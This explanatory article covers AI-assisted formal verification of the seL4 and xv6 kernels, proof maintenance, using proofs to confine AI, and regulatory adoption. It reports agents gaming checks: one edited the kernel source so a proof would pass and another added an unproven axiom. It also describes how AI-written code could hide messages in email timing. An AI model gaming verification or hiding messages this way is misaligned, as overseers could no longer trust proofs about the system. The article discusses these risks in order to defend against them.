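1. Isabelle shows what remains to be proved, and a small model trained on steps from existing seL4 proofs suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each suggestion. If it rejects one, a program tries to repair it, for example by substituting a similar lemma that exists.
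3. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any branch of the search that contains one.
4. The search continues from the branch that the model rates most promising. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's own automatic tool, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof.

One of the theorems states that swapping two capabilities leaves no pointers to deleted objects. The human proof has three steps, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, working without the search, both failed to prove the theorem. They misused a command central to seL4's proofs and cited lemmas that do not exist.

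The 77.6% covers theorems that people had already stated and knew to be true. Much of the effort in 2009 went into discovering which invariants to prove, so the figure does not mean that AI could have done three-quarters of the original work. A better guide to the practical benefit is a test where the system worked alongside experts and reduced their proof-writing by 71.1% on average.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

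In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT reported that AI agents under their direction had verified an entire kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like teaching system that was not designed for verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the method and result.

Their best-known theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a fixed list of error messages on the screen. This covers the kernel and the programs that carry out the command, on eight cores at once, even if the power fails partway through. The proof is about the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers the boot and assembly code, which seL4's proofs assume to be correct.

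The proof uses the official formal model of RISC-V processors, which includes page tables and interrupts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory and of devices that write directly to memory. This level of detail exposed faults that a proof about C code would miss. For instance, after a new program started, a core could run instructions left over from an earlier program that had used the same memory. The emulator used to test xv6 does not reproduce that behaviour. In total, the project found 11 bugs in xv6.

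The theorems leave out two properties that matter for confining an AI. They do not show that programs keep making progress, so a kernel that hung at startup would satisfy them. They also do not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox that blocks six system calls, including those for opening files and stopping other programs. They proved that any program can run inside it without changing files, except those already open when it started. But the program can still write to the screen, so the theorem allows any output until the next restart. The program could print a fake command prompt, and the user would have no way to tell.

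| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Code covered by the proof | C | Machine code, including boot and assembly code |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Every system call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved later | Not proved |
| Access control | Capabilities | Separate processes and a simple sandbox |
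| Length of proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Work | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers and their agents |

The agents ran for a recorded 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for the proof checker. The true total is higher because some records are missing. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several cloud machines. Subscriptions charge a flat fee, so their price does not reflect what the computing cost Anthropic.

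Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent a little under seven person-months on the xv6 proof, if both worked on nothing else. seL4's proof took 11 person-years even without its general tools and libraries, roughly 20 times as much. AI does not explain all of that difference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on a proof assistant, a logic for concurrent programs and a processor model that other people had spent years developing. They had worked on verified file systems for more than a decade, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. seL4's team had to find out whether such a proof was possible. But the xv6 proof covers harder matters, such as several cores running the kernel at once, and seL4's developers do not expect to finish their own multicore proofs until 2028.

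AI has also written proofs about ordinary software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Many proofs of this kind are narrower than a proof about a kernel, and some show only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

### Keeping a proof up to date

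Changing one line of xv6 can move addresses throughout its machine code, which breaks proofs everywhere. Human proof engineers would hardly tolerate that. The agents updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new version added a check and the specification had to change too.

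Most of these versions contained small fixes, so the figures do not show how much work a new feature on the scale of seL4's reply capabilities would take. Changing an existing specification was the slowest part of the project because many proofs depended on it. Even so, agents can now do the tedious part of maintenance on a large scale. One agent, with some supervision, translated the entire proof into Lean, another proof assistant. The Lean version is about half as long and takes a fifth of the time to check.

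The agents were poor at choosing what to prove. Their first specifications for the file system described individual bytes on the disk, which made the proofs unmanageable, so the researchers made the agents define files and directories. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The researchers threw its work away and started again with a more precise request. They typed about 60 instructions a day, most of them short.

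### What people still have to check

When proofs take less work to produce, mistakes in specifications become relatively more important. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to file away the notes on finished work. It replied that the proof that files survive a crash was unfinished. The checker had accepted the theorem, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about the files a user had saved. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full.

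To understand the theorem about `echo`, a person must read about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines of the processor model, far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof. The specifications of individual functions inside the kernel need much less scrutiny, because an error that matters would usually make the final proof fail. Designers can use the same approach for an AI system by proving one short statement about the whole system, such as who can receive mail from Alice's assistant, and reading that statement very carefully.

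Proofs that take little effort to produce also help people test a specification. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they had an agent try to prove it, expecting it to fail, and they learned what they had overlooked from where the proof got stuck.

No proof can test the hardware model, so the researchers ran 77 small programs on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences between the results and the model. The most serious was that their model handled disk requests in order, whereas the emulator sometimes did not. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model, in which one core could restore a page-table entry that another had just cleared. The proof still assumes that cores see each other's writes in a stricter order than RISC-V requires, so it does not apply to every chip that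 follows the standard.

### Proofs written by the AI they confine

An AI might soon write the proofs for its own sandbox. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof even if the AI being confined wrote it. For that reason, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models.

The argument holds only for the proof itself, not for the statement, the assumptions or the code. Agents could not prove one fact about xv6 because the kernel had a real bug. One agent changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would go through. On another attempt, an agent added a new axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic job lists every axiom that the final theorem uses.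 Nothing suggests that these agents were trying to deceive anyone, but a hostile AI would have the same options.

Letting the AI write the code as well creates a subtler risk. Suppose the assistant writes Alice's gateway, and the theorem restricts who may receive mail but not when the gateway sends it. The code could then hide a message in the timing of the emails, and the proof would still be valid.

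The checker also has to run where the AI cannot alter its result. Files for some proof assistants, including Isabelle and Lean, can contain program code that runs during checking, so the checker should run in its own sandbox. A second, independent checker guards against flaws in the first. If people settle the code, the statement to be proved and the permitted axioms beforehand, accepting a proof from an untrusted AI carries little danger, because the worst the AI can do is fail to find a proof or falsely claim to have one.

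### Growing inside the old system

Even if proofs cost nothing, people would still have to replace the software they already run. Peterson and colleagues regarded this as the main obstacle in 2017. They wrote that people had built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on foundations that could not be made secure, and that it was very hard to win support for rebuilding it from scratch.

Peterson and colleagues proposed overcoming the obstacles to adoption through a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A new system first grows inside the old one and works with it, without competing directly. Once the new system is widespread, people move over and the old one becomes obsolete, much as personal computers displaced mainframes. Peterson and colleagues also compared the process to building codes that require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate. They cited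 running Linux on top of seL4 as one example of a promising start.

The clearest current case is in satellites. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have built a platform for satellite software on seL4, and DornerWorks is adding the ability to run an operator's entire existing software in a virtual machine. Engineers can then move applications out of the virtual machine one at a time, much as Boeing's did on the Little Bird, with working software at every stage, and leave the less critical ones there. Heiser's group has been working on running Windows as a guest on LionsOS, and planned to demonstrate it at the 2026 summit.

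Peterson and colleagues considered capability-based upgrades to the US electric grid's software by far the most urgent of their recommendations. ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy and transport, has since evaluated seL4 for running safety functions beside less critical services on the same hardware. Its engineers want to update the less critical parts without recertifying the safety functions each time.

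Peterson and colleagues wrote that a major breach would probably lead organisations to spend more on established methods rather than speed up adoption, because an emergency is a bad time to try something that looks experimental. A microkernel can also succeed commercially without a proof, as BlackBerry's unverified QNX has done, running in more than 275 million cars.

### Government users and a European standard

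Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is one of seL4's more committed users. It began studying the kernel in 2016 to see how the proofs could fit into its assessments of secure systems, and has since invested in the surrounding tools and worked on several products built on seL4.

Most buyers have less reason to pay for proof. A panel at the 2026 summit discussed what its organisers describe as a deadlock, in which authorities will not require formal verification until its tools and services are mature, and companies will not pay to mature them until there is a market, which depends partly on the authorities. Martin Dehnel-Wild, who chaired the panel and is chief scientist of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, blames the field itself for much of the delay. He says it has promised too much, produced tools that are painful to use and too often stayed in the laboratory.

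European regulation may give verified systems an advantage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for the Act, and authorities will presume that a product that follows the relevant standard complies with it.

Early drafts of the standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, points out that this would have penalised verified systems, because their makers would have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors, even after proving that there were none. Andronick submitted three additions under which formal verification establishes functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafting group accepted all three. The additions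 would let makers use a proof as evidence, though nothing in Andronick's account suggests that every operating system would need one.

The public consultation on the August draft of ETSI's standard *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) ran until 25 October. On 11 November, the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the drafts were awaiting a formal vote and that their wording could still change.
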